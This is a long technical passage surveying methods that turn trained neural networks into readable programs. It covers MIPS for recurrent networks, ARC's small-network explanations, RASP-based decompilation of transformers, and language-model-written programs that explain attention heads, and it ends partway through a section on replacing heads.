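*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) introduces MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), a method that works out which quantities a recurrent network stores in its hidden state and writes Python code that updates them. By contrast, methods that learn automata by queries treat the network as a black box, or use its hidden states only to decide which strings to test.

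Python code needs five variables to add up the last five numbers in a list, whereas an automaton needs ten billion states if each number can take 100 values.

### From training to code

In these networks, one feed-forward part computes the next hidden state from the old state and the next input, and another computes the output from the hidden state. MIPS has five steps:

1. Train networks of different sizes to find the smallest that solves the task. A size counts as sufficient if one of five training runs gets everything right on a test batch of 65,536 examples.
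2. Simplify the weights without changing what the network computes.
3. Run the network on the training examples, collect the hidden states and group them into clusters.
4. Label each cluster with bits or whole numbers. The network's two parts then become lookup tables.
5. Find a short formula for each table and insert the formulas into a Python loop.

The second step is necessary because trained weights look random even when the network does something simple. Many sets of weights compute the same function. If we multiply every hidden state by an invertible matrix A and adjust the weights to compensate, the outputs stay the same, but the matrix W that updates the state becomes AWA⁻¹. MIPS chooses A so that nearly all entries of AWA⁻¹ are zero, then rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number. In the code for adding the last five numbers, this step replaced lines such as `next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480`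 with code that stored the five numbers and added them.

### Finding whole numbers in the states

Suppose the hidden state is a single number, and the clusters are at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between neighbours are 1.5, 3 and 1.5, all multiples of 1.5. Subtracting 0.2 and dividing by 1.5 turns the states into the integers 1, 2, 4 and 5. No training example reached 4.7, the state that would correspond to 3, but a formula fitted to the other integers may still handle it correctly.

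When the hidden state has several numbers, the clusters form a lattice, a regular grid that may be slanted and have gaps. MIPS looks for a matrix A and an offset b such that every state is close to Ak + b, where k is a list of whole numbers. Because the states are noisy, MIPS tries several tolerances and keeps the lattice with the shortest description.

The offset is partly arbitrary. An offset of 1.7 would have given 0, 1, 3 and 4. This is why the programs contain odd constants, as in this one for an object moving under gravity:

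- Start with a = 72 and b = 513.
- At each step, replace a with a − x + 1 and b with −a + b + x + 71, using the old a and b in both.
- Output b − 513.

If we call 72 − a the velocity and b − 513 the position, each step adds x − 1 to the velocity and then adds the new velocity to the position. The program is right, but the reader has to do some algebra to recognise the physics.

### An adder in four clusters

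One network adds two binary numbers, reading one bit of each at a time, starting with the lowest. Its hidden states form four tight clusters, enough to store two bits. MIPS tries all 24 ways of labelling the clusters 00, 01, 10 and 11 and keeps the labelling that gives the shortest program. One bit turns out to be the output and the other the carry:

| Number of 1s among the old carry and the two input bits | New output | New carry |
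|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

The generated code adds numbers the way people do on paper, with `b` as the carry and `c` and `d` as the input bits. The new output is `b ^ c ^ d`, where `^` gives 1 when exactly one of its two operands is 1, and the new carry is `b+c+d>1`. To add 3 and 1, the program reads the pairs 1 and 1, 1 and 0, then 0 and 0. It outputs 0, 0 and 1, which is 4 with the lowest bit first.

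Other programs are harder to read. For "and", MIPS produced a condition with six alternatives and two stored bits, although `c and d` would have been enough.

### Which tasks it solved

The benchmark has 62 tasks, each turning one or two lists of 10 or 20 items into a new list. Michaud and colleagues left out any task that their networks had not learned perfectly. They counted a task as solved only if the Python program was 100% accurate on it, and MIPS solved 32 tasks by this standard.

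| Kind of task | Solved |
|---|---|
| Copying the current or an earlier item | 7 of 7 |
| Sums of all or the last few numbers | 7 of 7 |
| Bitwise "and", "or", "not" and "exclusive or" | 4 of 4 |
| Parity | 5 of 7 |
| Differences and absolute values | 3 of 4 |
| Simple physics | 3 of 4 |
| Adding two numbers digit by digit, in bases 2 to 7 | 1 of 6 |
| Running totals modulo 3 to 8 | 1 of 6 |
| Minimum, maximum and majority | 0 of 5 |
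| Binary division | 0 of 3 |
| Other patterns, such as palindromes and balanced brackets | 1 of 9 |

Judging by the published layer sizes, 23 of the 62 networks have no nonlinear step at all. MIPS solved 21 of these but only 11 of the other 39, so matrix algebra can largely explain most of the networks it solved. The 32 solved networks are also small, with about 30 weights in the adder and fewer than 1,000 in every case.

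A linear network can even compute "or" if its output is rounded. The formula 0.25 + 0.5s + 0.5t gives 0.25, 0.75 or 1.25, which round to 0, 1 and 1. This formula would produce exactly the published training error for "or". Agreement between these programs and their networks therefore has to be judged after rounding.

### Why it failed on the others

Michaud and colleagues give two main reasons, the first of which is noise. On a task that subtracts absolute values, a few entries in the lookup table were wrong, so MIPS could not find a formula, although a person could still see the rule.

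The second reason is that some networks store information on a continuous scale, as those for the majority tasks did. This may be common outside the benchmark. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) cites networks that classify the sentiment of a text by moving the hidden state along a line as evidence accumulates. Converting positions on such a line to whole numbers could discard what the network stores. State-space models, a newer kind of recurrent network that can serve as a language model, often update their states linearly, so the simplification step could carry over to them, though the clustering step might not. *Weights to Code* (2026) avoids the problem by designing a transformer with discrete internal values, but this doesn't help with networks that already exist.

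Limits on the search probably explain some other failures. The networks for the running maximum and minimum each have a single hidden number and almost no test error, so their states should be easy to decode. But the formula search had no maximum operation, and it also lacked the division needed for the usual substitute, (a + x + |a − x|)/2. For addition in base 3, the formula (carry + s + t) mod 3 has seven symbols, but the search stopped at six.

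Labelling also quickly becomes impractical as the number of bits grows. Three bits give eight clusters and 40,320 possible labellings, while four bits give sixteen clusters and about 21 trillion labellings. MIPS solved the task of computing the parity of the last three bits, which requires three stored bits, but not the parity of the last four, which requires four.

### What a disagreement check would add

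MIPS has no counterexample loop. Michaud and colleagues tested each program against the correct answers to the task and did not search for inputs on which it differed from the network. This matters less than usual in their benchmark, because the networks also had to be correct, and a correct program would agree with a correct network. But the benchmark therefore contains no network with a known flaw, so we can't tell from it whether MIPS would reproduce one. Query-based extraction has reproduced such flaws, for example with the LSTM that had learned the wrong rule about even numbers of 0s and 1s.

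The network tests also covered a smaller share of the possible inputs for some tasks than for others. A list of ten bits has only 1,024 possible values, so a test batch of 65,536 random examples almost certainly includes all of them. Two such lists have 1,048,576 combinations, and a batch covers about 6% of these. A network that was wrong on ten combinations would pass a batch about half the time.

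For the adder, Michaud and colleagues used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, to prove that the program correctly adds any two 10-bit numbers. The proof covers only the program, not the network. Running the network on all 1,048,576 pairs would take seconds and show whether it also adds them correctly. Michaud and colleagues present the later journal version of their work as a step towards turning AI models into code that people can verify with proofs like this one.

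The same exhaustive check would work for 11 of the 32 solved tasks, because their inputs are lists of ten bits. The other 21 take whole numbers, and ten numbers with 100 possible values each make 10²⁰ lists, too many to check. However, most of those 21 networks are linear, and so are their programs. The difference between a network and its program is therefore linear too, and one short calculation gives its largest value over a bounded range.

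A verifier could extend the adder's check to numbers of any length. It would draw a small box around each of the four clusters and try to prove that each of the four possible input pairs takes every point in a box to the box the program predicts. If all sixteen proofs succeeded and every point in each box gave the right output after rounding, the program and network would agree however long the numbers were. Zhu and colleagues use the same reasoning in their invariants for controllers.

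If a check found a counterexample, MIPS could run the network on it and add the new hidden states to its collection. In the earlier example, a new state at 5.45 would not fit a spacing of 1.5, so MIPS would have to halve the spacing to 0.75. When a lookup table is noisy, MIPS could propose the formula that fits most entries, then use a check to find out whether the network's final outputs ever differ from the program's.

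Long lists are a likely source of counterexamples. Suppose a network keeps a running total but multiplies the old total by 0.9999 at each step, and MIPS rounds that factor to 1. With ten numbers up to 99, the error stays below one half, so rounding the network's total removes it. But a 99 shrinks by almost 1 over the next 100 steps, and the network's total no longer matches the program's.

### Coding models since GPT-4 Turbo

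Michaud and colleagues compared MIPS with GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model. For each task, GPT-4 Turbo was given example lists and had three attempts to write a program. It solved 30 tasks, including 11 that MIPS did not, while MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. The comparison is now mainly of historical interest. It also doesn't compare explanations of the network, because GPT-4 Turbo was given only examples of the task.

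Current language models can translate a network into Python directly from its weights. Goworek and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra translate the Breakout network, which took them about six and four minutes, respectively. The two models also translated three weaker Breakout networks, one of which scored only 1 point on average. Their programs matched these networks in every state tested, including the networks' mistakes. But language models had written these networks too.

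Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, tested Astra more broadly, on 1,461 problems about small networks, some of them recurrent. Astra could analyse the weights with Python but could run a network at most 50 times. It solved all 448 problems in which the weights alone determine the answer. These included 15 verification problems, a category that includes the disagreement check, in which a model must either certify that two networks agree throughout a region or give a point where they differ.

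Of Astra's 243 failures, 241 involved weights learned from data. In the failures that Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani analysed, Astra relied on a false assumption without checking it, such as that a nonlinear network was linear. A search for counterexamples could expose this kind of mistake.

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) includes reading tasks in which models cannot run the networks. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.928 out of 1 on these tasks and Opus 5.5 scored 0.744. But the answers are particular facts, such as which environment a network was trained in, and a model can find them without recovering a whole program.

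### Ten parameters explained, 432 unexplained

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC's *AlgZoo* describes attempts to understand three of the recurrent networks, which find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

ARC asks for an estimate of the network's accuracy that someone can deduce from the weights, without running the network on samples. The explanation does not have to be a program. A program that simply solves the task would leave out the network's mistakes, which the estimate has to account for.

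The smallest network has ten parameters and reads two numbers, so the second-largest is just the smaller one. A version that ARC built by hand works like this:

- Its two hidden units end up holding ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁).
- If the first unit is positive, x₀ is smaller. If the second is positive, x₁ is smaller.

The trained network does nearly the same, but in some regions it weights the two numbers slightly differently, by about one part in 2,000, so it can choose wrongly when they are almost equal. From this mismatch, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The program "return the position of the smaller number" is always right, so it disagrees with the network only on the inputs the network gets wrong. A check of 530 sampled inputs would find none of them about 96% of the time.

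ARC judges whether an explanation is complete by counting its surprise in bits. Each fact about the weights that could have turned out otherwise adds to the total. For this network, the signs and rough sizes of the weights add 14 bits, four further comparisons add 4, and the near-equality of the two weightings adds about 22. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total does not exceed the bits of selection that training needed to find its weights, and thinks this network's total of about 40 bits plausibly meets that standard.

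The second network has 32 parameters, reads three numbers and is 98.5% accurate. ARC believes it more or less understands this one. The third has 432 parameters and 16 hidden neurons, reads ten numbers and is 95.3% accurate. ARC has only partly explained it. Two of its neurons, which we can call p and q, approximately follow these rules:

new p = ReLU(p + q), and new q = ReLU(x − p − q).

| Input | p | q | p + q |
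|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Neurons p and q together track the largest number so far, with p holding the previous maximum and q the latest increase. Other neurons use p and q to compute the maximum with one item left out. This differs from the overall maximum only when the omitted item is the largest, in which case it equals the second-largest number.

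ARC used this idea to build a network by hand with 22 hidden neurons and 99% accuracy. It solves the task better than the trained network, which makes almost five times as many mistakes, but it does not faithfully describe how the trained network works. ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to neurons in its own design. Eleven of the sixteen trained neurons remain unexplained, most of them densely connected to the others, and the errors in the approximate rules grow as the analysis reaches more complicated neurons.

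ARC has challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy from its weights as precisely as random sampling can with the same amount of computation. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports a method that beats sampling on a related problem, but for wide feed-forward networks with random weights. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough just to match sampling on most of the larger networks in its collection, including the one with 432 parameters.

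## Can an ordinary trained transformer be decompiled?

Python loops suit recurrent networks because both update a state one step at a time. A transformer applies the same few operations at every position, and in 2021 Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed a program language around those operations. They called it RASP, for Restricted Access Sequence Processing. It has three main kinds of operation:

- Select compares positions and determines which ones each position reads from, such as "the position just before this one" or "every earlier position with the same symbol". This corresponds to the scores in an attention head.
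- Aggregate averages some value over the selected positions, as attention does.
- An element-wise operation computes a new value at each position from the values already there, as an MLP does.

Three lines in a dialect of RASP are enough to find the most frequent symbol in a string such as "obro":

1. `a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)` averages the symbols over all positions. The selector is empty, so every position counts equally, and the result is each symbol's share of the string: 1/2 for o and 1/4 each for b and r.
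2. `logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(q==k))` gives each symbol a score in proportion to its share.
3. `prediction = softmax(logits1)` turns the scores into probabilities, and o gets the highest.

RASP programs can also be used to estimate how large a transformer a task needs. According to Bau Lab's *RASP*, a set of course notes, transformers trained on tasks such as sorting and reversing strings generally needed about as many layers and heads as the RASP programs predicted. This is consistent with trained transformers running such programs, but they might solve the tasks in some other way.

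### Easier versions of the problem

Tracr, a compiler published in 2023, turns a RASP program into the weights of a transformer that runs it. A decompiler would recover the program from the weights. *Decompiling Tracr Transformers* proposes using Tracr to produce training data for a decompiler by generating random RASP programs, compiling each one, and collecting the pairs of programs and weights. Applying such a decompiler to an ordinary trained transformer is difficult because its weights, unlike compiled ones, need not follow the layout of a program. Astra had the same problem with trained game networks.

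Another option is to train a transformer under constraints that make it easy to convert. Friedman, Wettig and Chen did this in 2023 with Transformer Programs, which convert directly into code but mostly handle categories and small ranges of values. In January 2026, *Weights to Code* introduced the Discrete Transformer, which also handles continuous quantities.

The Discrete Transformer stores each result as a separate number instead of adding it to a shared running total. Each attention head copies a number from a single position, and each small MLP usually combines two numbers. Each component starts training with a weighted mixture of its possible choices, which training gradually narrows to one. To extract the program, the researchers test whether each head always copies from a fixed distance back or copies the largest or smallest number in a window. They then fit a formula to each MLP's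 inputs and outputs.

The extracted Python programs scored 100% on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number outputs. On the other four, scores ranged from 99% for binary addition to 2% for a physics task involving magnetism. The programs also had small errors on five tasks with continuous quantities, which MIPS can't handle, such as the motion of a damped oscillator. The choice of tasks favoured the method, because the researchers left out any whose rule their formula search could not express.

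### Rewriting the network exactly

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (ICML 2026), Huang, Bakalova and colleagues decompile small versions of GPT-2 that they trained in the usual way. D-RASP, their dialect of RASP, uses the same softmax averages as real attention, so it can reproduce a network's arithmetic exactly. The three-line program above came from one of their networks.

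The translation multiplies out the network's own calculations. Each position starts with the list x = E·token + P·pos, where `token` encodes the symbol, `pos` encodes the position, and E and P contain trained weights. An attention head scores how much position i should read from position j by computing xᵢᵀMxⱼ, where M combines the head's query and key weights. Substituting the sum for x gives four terms, one for each pairing of symbols and positions:

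- symbol at i with symbol at j
- symbol at i with position j
- position i with symbol at j
- position i with position j

Each term becomes a `select` line with its own table, which makes the weights easier to interpret. The rows and columns of M correspond to hidden dimensions that usually mean nothing individually, but the table for the first term, EᵀME, has one row and one column for each symbol. A person can look up how strongly a position containing "b" reads from one containing "a".

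Later layers work the same way, except for layer normalisation. Before attention and before the MLP, it subtracts the mean from a position's list of numbers and divides the result by their standard deviation. This divisor depends on the input, so the terms no longer separate. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that a fixed constant can replace the divisor with almost no effect on the network's outputs. If this is true, the D-RASP program computes the same function as the network.

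The exact program is usually far too long to read, because it needs a separate variable for every route information can take through the network. In a network with four heads per layer, each layer passes every variable through each head, which turns one variable into five. The MLP then doubles the number, so two variables become 20 after one layer, 200 after two, 2,000 after three and 20,000 after four. Each head also needs a `select` line for every pair of variables that enter its layer.

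Of two networks trained to find the most frequent symbol, the one with one layer translates into 56 lines and the one with four layers into 16,201,616. By the same formula, the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers of 12 heads, would need more than 10³² lines.

### Cutting the program down

Huang and colleagues avoid writing out the long program by first removing whole connections between components, since each connection stands for many lines. Only then do they split the remaining connections into separate lines. To remove a connection, they replace whatever passes along it with a constant. This is a causal test, like the patching behind certified circuits, but it comes with no proof. An optimiser jointly learns the constants and which connections to keep, with penalties for each connection kept and for any change in the network's outputs.

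This pruning reduced both translations for the most frequent symbol, including the one with 16,201,616 lines, to the same three-line program.

The next step replaces the remaining tables of numbers with named patterns, or primitives, from a small library. For example, `k==q-1` means "read from the position just before this one". The library also has primitives for MLPs, such as "keep only the largest entry". Huang and colleagues accept a replacement if the program still matches the network about as often as before.

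In the published programs, primitives replaced 34% of the `select` operations, 30% of the `project` operations and 19% of the MLPs. The rest are tables and charts that a person has to interpret, so the line counts make the programs look more symbolic than they are. The sorting program has only five lines, but one line refers to a table of roughly 150 by 150 numbers and another to an MLP that matched no primitive.

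### A program that copies a string

The program for copying a string in which no symbol repeats is much easier to follow. Suppose the network reads a start marker, the numbers 1 3 4 2 and a separator. It must then write 1 3 4 2 and an end marker. The program has three main steps:

1. Each position looks one place back and stores the symbol there. The 3 stores 1, the 4 stores 3, and so on.
2. The latest position finds the earlier position whose stored symbol equals its own symbol. In other words, it finds what came after that symbol last time. The separator is an exception and finds what came after the start marker.
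3. The program outputs the symbol at the position it found.

| Latest symbol | Symbol found | Output |
|---|---|---|
| separator | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | separator | end marker |

In the last row, the program found a separator, which gives every number the same score, so a constant bias toward the end marker determines the output.

Researchers had already found this mechanism, known as an induction head, in real language models, and theorists had predicted it for this task. The library contains both patterns that the program needs, but it is not their only source, because the same patterns appear less cleanly in the network's tables before any primitive replaces those tables.

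The program also lets a reader predict a failure. In the string 1 3 4 3 2, both 4 and 2 follow a 3, so the program would read equally from both and could not determine which comes next.

The published scores for this program are hard to reconcile. The network copied over 99% of even the longest test strings correctly, and the program's accuracy was 100%, so the two should nearly always agree, but their reported agreement is 94%. The scores may come from different test conditions.

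### Which networks it works on

Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. A network length-generalises if it still works on the longer inputs. Earlier work had suggested that transformers do this on tasks that have short RASP programs, but nobody had shown that the trained networks contain such programs.

A network counts as decompiled if some program matches it on at least 90% of random inputs of up to 150 symbols. This standard is strict about each input, because a single different answer anywhere in the output makes the whole input a mismatch, but it is lenient in allowing mismatches on up to 10% of inputs.

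| Kind of task | Best network length-generalises? | Tasks | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | yes | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic | no | 3 | 0 |
| Formal language | yes | 14 | 9 |
| Formal language | no | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic failures were parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeated symbols. Some of the successes were on very easy tasks. For strings of 1s, the program ignores its input and always allows either another 1 or the end. Two other languages need only one table, which lists the symbols that can follow the current one. The networks are also small, with at most four layers and about three million weights.

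Primitives sometimes made a program much less faithful. Agreement fell from 92% to 80% for a network that takes three interleaved majority votes, and from 94% to 86% for one that counts from one number to another. For each task, the program from a different network stayed above 90% agreement.

Another experiment trained ten networks on each algorithmic task, with the same design but different random starting weights.

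| Task | Length-generalised | Decompiled | Different programs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent symbol | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Majority of bits | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Three interleaved majorities | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Counting | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Copying, no repeated symbol | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Copying, no repeated pair | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Reversing | 8 | 9 | 4 |

Length generalisation is a good but imperfect predictor of whether a network can be decompiled. At least three of these 80 networks generalised but could not be decompiled, and at least three could be decompiled but did not generalise. Running a network on longer inputs is easy, so it seems a sensible check before trying to decompile it.

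### Does failure mean that no short program exists?

Huang and colleagues regard the method's failures on networks that do not generalise as a finding about those networks. They think such a network probably relies on heuristics that no short program can express, so there is nothing for the method to extract.

Some of the evidence supports them. The addition network got only half its inputs right even at the lengths it was trained on, and so many mistakes may have no short description. Pruning also left most of the networks that failed densely connected when layer normalisation was unchanged.

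Huang and colleagues also took six networks that were nearly perfect on inputs of up to 50 symbols but poor on the longest ones, and tried to decompile them using only the shorter inputs. This worked for three of the six, so their behaviour on long inputs had prevented decompilation. The programs for the other three still almost never matched the networks' outputs, even though these networks were giving correct answers.

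This explanation works less well for the five languages on which the network generalised but decompilation failed. All five networks scored 100% at every length tested. Each language has an automaton with at most four states that predicts the allowed next symbols in valid strings, so a short program matches each network on the test inputs. One of the five is the language of brackets nested at most three deep. The method succeeded for depths of two, four and twelve, and nothing about depth three makes it harder to describe.

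The translation failed on these five networks because it assumes that a constant can replace the divisor in layer normalisation, not because the exact programs were too long. Three of the networks have one layer with one head, and the full D-RASP program for a network of that size has about 13 lines before pruning. If D-RASP had an operation for dividing by the standard deviation, these networks would have exact programs of about that length, although one line would still be an unexplained MLP.

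The program language may also be too weak in other ways. One of the five languages consists of strings that end in a 0 followed by any number of 2s. A two-state automaton recognises it by tracking whether the last symbol other than 2 was a 0. C-RASP, a dialect based on counting, provably cannot express this language, and Huang and colleagues note that their failure fits that result. If this explains the failure, it reflects a limit of counting programs, and the network's behaviour is still simple.

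I think the failures show only that the search could not find a short program of this kind for the network. One may still exist, because pruning adjusts connections gradually and can miss a good program. A CEGIS synthesiser could prove that no program up to a given size fits the examples. Nobody has done this for D-RASP, and the tables of arbitrary numbers would make it difficult.

### What a counterexample search would add

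The pruning method uses random inputs instead of a counterexample loop. It draws ten per step, for at most 5,000 steps in each main stage, and then measures agreement on more random inputs.

A program that matches a network on 94% of inputs would disagree with it about 32 times in the first check of the PAC schedule, which uses 530 random inputs. The researchers could sort these counterexamples by length or by the symbols involved, or prune again with extra weight on them, to find out which removed connection mattered. The published method instead accepts the program once it matches the network on more than 90% of inputs.

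When a program matches the network almost perfectly, the search for counterexamples has to be more selective, and how the program works can guide it. The program for the most frequent symbol ignores order, so an investigator could take a string in which two symbols nearly tie and shuffle it. If the network's answer changes, at least one of the two orders is a counterexample. The program for brackets nested at most four deep compares the shares of opening and closing brackets in the string so far. One bracket makes up less than 1% of a string of 150 symbols, so long, almost balanced strings are the hardest cases and a good place to search.

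Another gap is that, for the formal languages, Huang and colleagues trained and tested their networks only on valid strings. Their program for repeats of "10" looks only at the current symbol, so it would allow a string to end after "110", which is invalid. The tests do not show whether the network does the same. Adriaensen and Maene's results suggest that it might, but running the network on a few such strings would settle it.

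Some of the networks are small enough to check exhaustively on short inputs. There are only about two million strings of up to 20 bits, so a computer could quickly compare the majority network with its program on all of them. Checking longer strings would require a solver that can handle the exponentials in softmax, which the piecewise-linear formulas for ReLU networks do not cover.

### Is the program the only one?

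Even if a program matches a transformer on every input and passes causal tests, another program might do equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes whether exactly one of a and b is true. Logic gates can compute this in several ways, such as "a or b, but not both" or "a without b, or b without a".

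Two candidate algorithms both got a perfect score for interchange interventions on this network, and each fitted several different groups of neurons. A search that started from the network instead found many circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and each circuit had several valid interpretations. A perfect interchange score therefore rules out many wrong explanations but does not identify a single right one.

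Decompilation leaves less freedom than this, because the weights determine the full D-RASP program and the only choices are made during pruning. Huang and colleagues repeated the pruning with different penalties on 21 networks. For ten of them, every run that reached 90% agreement gave the same program. For 17, every run gave either a smaller or a larger version of the published computation graph. This is encouraging, but all the runs used the same kind of search on the same translation, so they were unlikely to find an explanation with a different structure.

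Different networks can use different programs for the same task. Decompiling the ten networks trained to copy strings without repeated pairs produced four different programs. The program can also change during training. In one run on this task, the network after 3,300 steps matched the current symbol and the previous one separately, then added the results. The final network used its MLP to combine three symbols before matching them. Both versions copied more than 99% of the longest strings correctly, so an overseer who had decompiled the earlier one could not tell from the accuracy that the explanation was outdated.

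*Weights to Code* deliberately produces such alternatives. For a simulated spring, the Discrete Transformer usually learns the rule yₜ = yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂ + xₜ. When the researchers hid the two most recent outputs from the model, it learned yₜ = −yₜ₋₃ + xₜ + xₜ₋₁. Substituting the first rule into itself gives the second, so no test of outputs can show which rule a network uses.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask the narrower question of whether two networks share a program, without having to identify the program. They treat two programs as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour, then check how often a network's internal values resemble those of its own variant more than those of the other network. If the two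 networks share a program, this should happen only about half the time, which gives a score near 1. If it always happens, the score is 0.

They tried this on the task of checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six RASP programs, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 transformers from each. All 600 were at least 96% accurate, so their answers alone would hardly distinguish them. Networks made from the same program scored high, while scores averaged 0.43 among different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs.

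The method also works on language models. One task was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with the right name. Earlier studies had found that the GPT-2 and Pythia model families use different circuits for this. The scores averaged 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between the two. Sun and Toneva suggest that researchers could therefore explain a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one that shares its program. To do this, researchers must already know which parts of each model matter for the task, and they still have to extract the program from the small model.

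Huang and colleagues doubt that anyone could decompile an entire language model into a short RASP program, because its training covers grammar, facts about the world and many separate skills. They think the model may contain short programs for particular tasks, as induction heads suggest. Their method has not been tried on a language model. A more modest target is a program for a single attention head.

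## Can language models write programs that explain attention heads?

A language model can write Python, so it can act as the synthesiser for a program language far too large for a solver to search. Hayes and colleagues used one this way to explain individual attention heads in ordinary pretrained transformers.

In earlier work, language models wrote explanations in English. GPT-4, for example, described what makes individual neurons in GPT-2 respond, such as words related to the military. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), its descriptions matched the behaviour of more than 1,000 neurons well but failed for the vast majority. English can also be vague. A Python function makes exact predictions that a computer can score, and it can replace part of an attention head's computation inside the network.

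### From attention tables to Python

The method handles one head at a time:

1. Run the transformer on simple stories and record the head's attention tables.
2. List the word pairs with the largest weights (the top 2.5%) and show the list to a language model.
3. Ask it for a Python function that takes only the sentence and returns the whole attention table. The function can use standard language-processing libraries, for instance to find each word's part of speech.
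4. Score the function, show the language model the sentences on which it did best and worst, and ask for a revised version.
5. Keep whichever version scores higher on sentences held back for this purpose.

To explain a head, the language model has to recognise the pattern in its attention weights. In one head in GPT-2's first layer, given a sentence ending "Lily said with a smile.", the word "smile" puts 0.993 of its attention on itself and the full stop puts 0.968 on itself. A function that makes every token attend only to itself would match these weights almost perfectly.

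Hayes and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to write candidate programs to explain all 1,664 attention heads in BERT, GPT-2, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B. It wrote fewer than 4,000 programs for about $150, or nine cents per head.

### The overlap score

The score is the intersection over union of the head's table A and the program's table P:

overlap = Σ min(Aᵢⱼ, Pᵢⱼ) / Σ max(Aᵢⱼ, Pᵢⱼ)

In GPT-2 and the Llama models, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token in a two-token text must attend to itself. The second token might give 0.6 of its attention to the first and 0.4 to itself, while the program sends all attention to the first token.

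| Attention | Head | Program | Smaller value | Larger value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token to first | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First token to second | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second token to first | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Second token to second | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 2.4 |

The overlap is 1.6/2.4, or 67%. The program misplaces 0.4 of the 2 units of attention, or 20%. Every row of both tables sums to one, so a program that misplaces a share m of the attention always scores (1 − m)/(1 + m). A score of 69% therefore means the program misplaces about 18% of the attention, and a score of 79% means about 12%.

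Every program for these models gets the first row right, which inflates scores on short texts. On a two-token text, a program that is completely wrong about the second token still scores 33%.

### How well the programs fit

For each head, Hayes and colleagues also tried the programs written for the model's other heads and recorded the best score. The best programs had a mean overlap of 69% on GPT-2, 74% on TinyLlama and 79% on Llama-3B. Most heads in BERT, where tokens can attend in both directions, scored low.

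An appendix gives lower figures for two of the models, with no explanation of the difference:

| Model | Heads | Best program, main text | Best program, appendix | Program written for that head, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 144 | 69% | 61% | 46% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 704 | 74% | 67% | 28% |
| Llama-3B | 672 | 79% | – | – |

Hayes and colleagues suggest that scores rise with model size because heads in larger models are more specialised. The size of the program library could also contribute. The library had 144 programs for GPT-2 and 704 for TinyLlama, and the best of 704 programs will tend to score higher than the best of 144 even if the heads are equally hard to describe.

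Many of the heads are also easy to describe because they send most of their attention to the first token, regardless of the sentence. Programs for this pattern fit a substantial share of GPT-2's heads. The study compared its programs with uniform attention and attention to randomly chosen tokens, but not with a one-line program that always picks the first token. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the 69% required insight into the heads.

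### Programs written for other heads

Only about six of GPT-2's 144 heads, and one of TinyLlama's 704, were best explained by the program written for them. This shows that the language model mostly failed to work out what the head it was looking at does. The best programs are no less faithful as a result, because each is scored against the head it ends up explaining. A TinyLlama program with the average score of 28% misplaces more than half of its own head's attention. The good fits came from writing hundreds of plausible programs and testing all of them on every head, which is closer to listing programs and checking each one than to working out a program from a head's behaviour.

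The comments in a borrowed program also describe the head it was written for, so a reader should ignore them and rely on what the code does.

One possible reason for the poor first attempts is that language models fall back on familiar patterns. The prompt encouraged this by suggesting patterns such as attention to the previous token or to the main word of a phrase, and one program for a BERT head added a diagonal stripe that the real table lacked. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found a similar habit when Claude Opus 5.5 read the raw weights of small image classifiers without tools. The model correctly identified networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photos of vehicles and animals, but also named CIFAR-10 for three networks trained on pictures of fast food. When Ahmed scrambled a network's weights, CIFAR-10 was still its best guess.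 These were mostly single runs, but they are a good reason to score each of a language model's explanations against the network.

### Replacing the heads

A high overlap doesn't show that a program captures what matters about a head, because the attention it misplaces could be the important part. Hayes and colleagues therefore put the programs' tables into the running models, starting with the heads that had the highest overlap.

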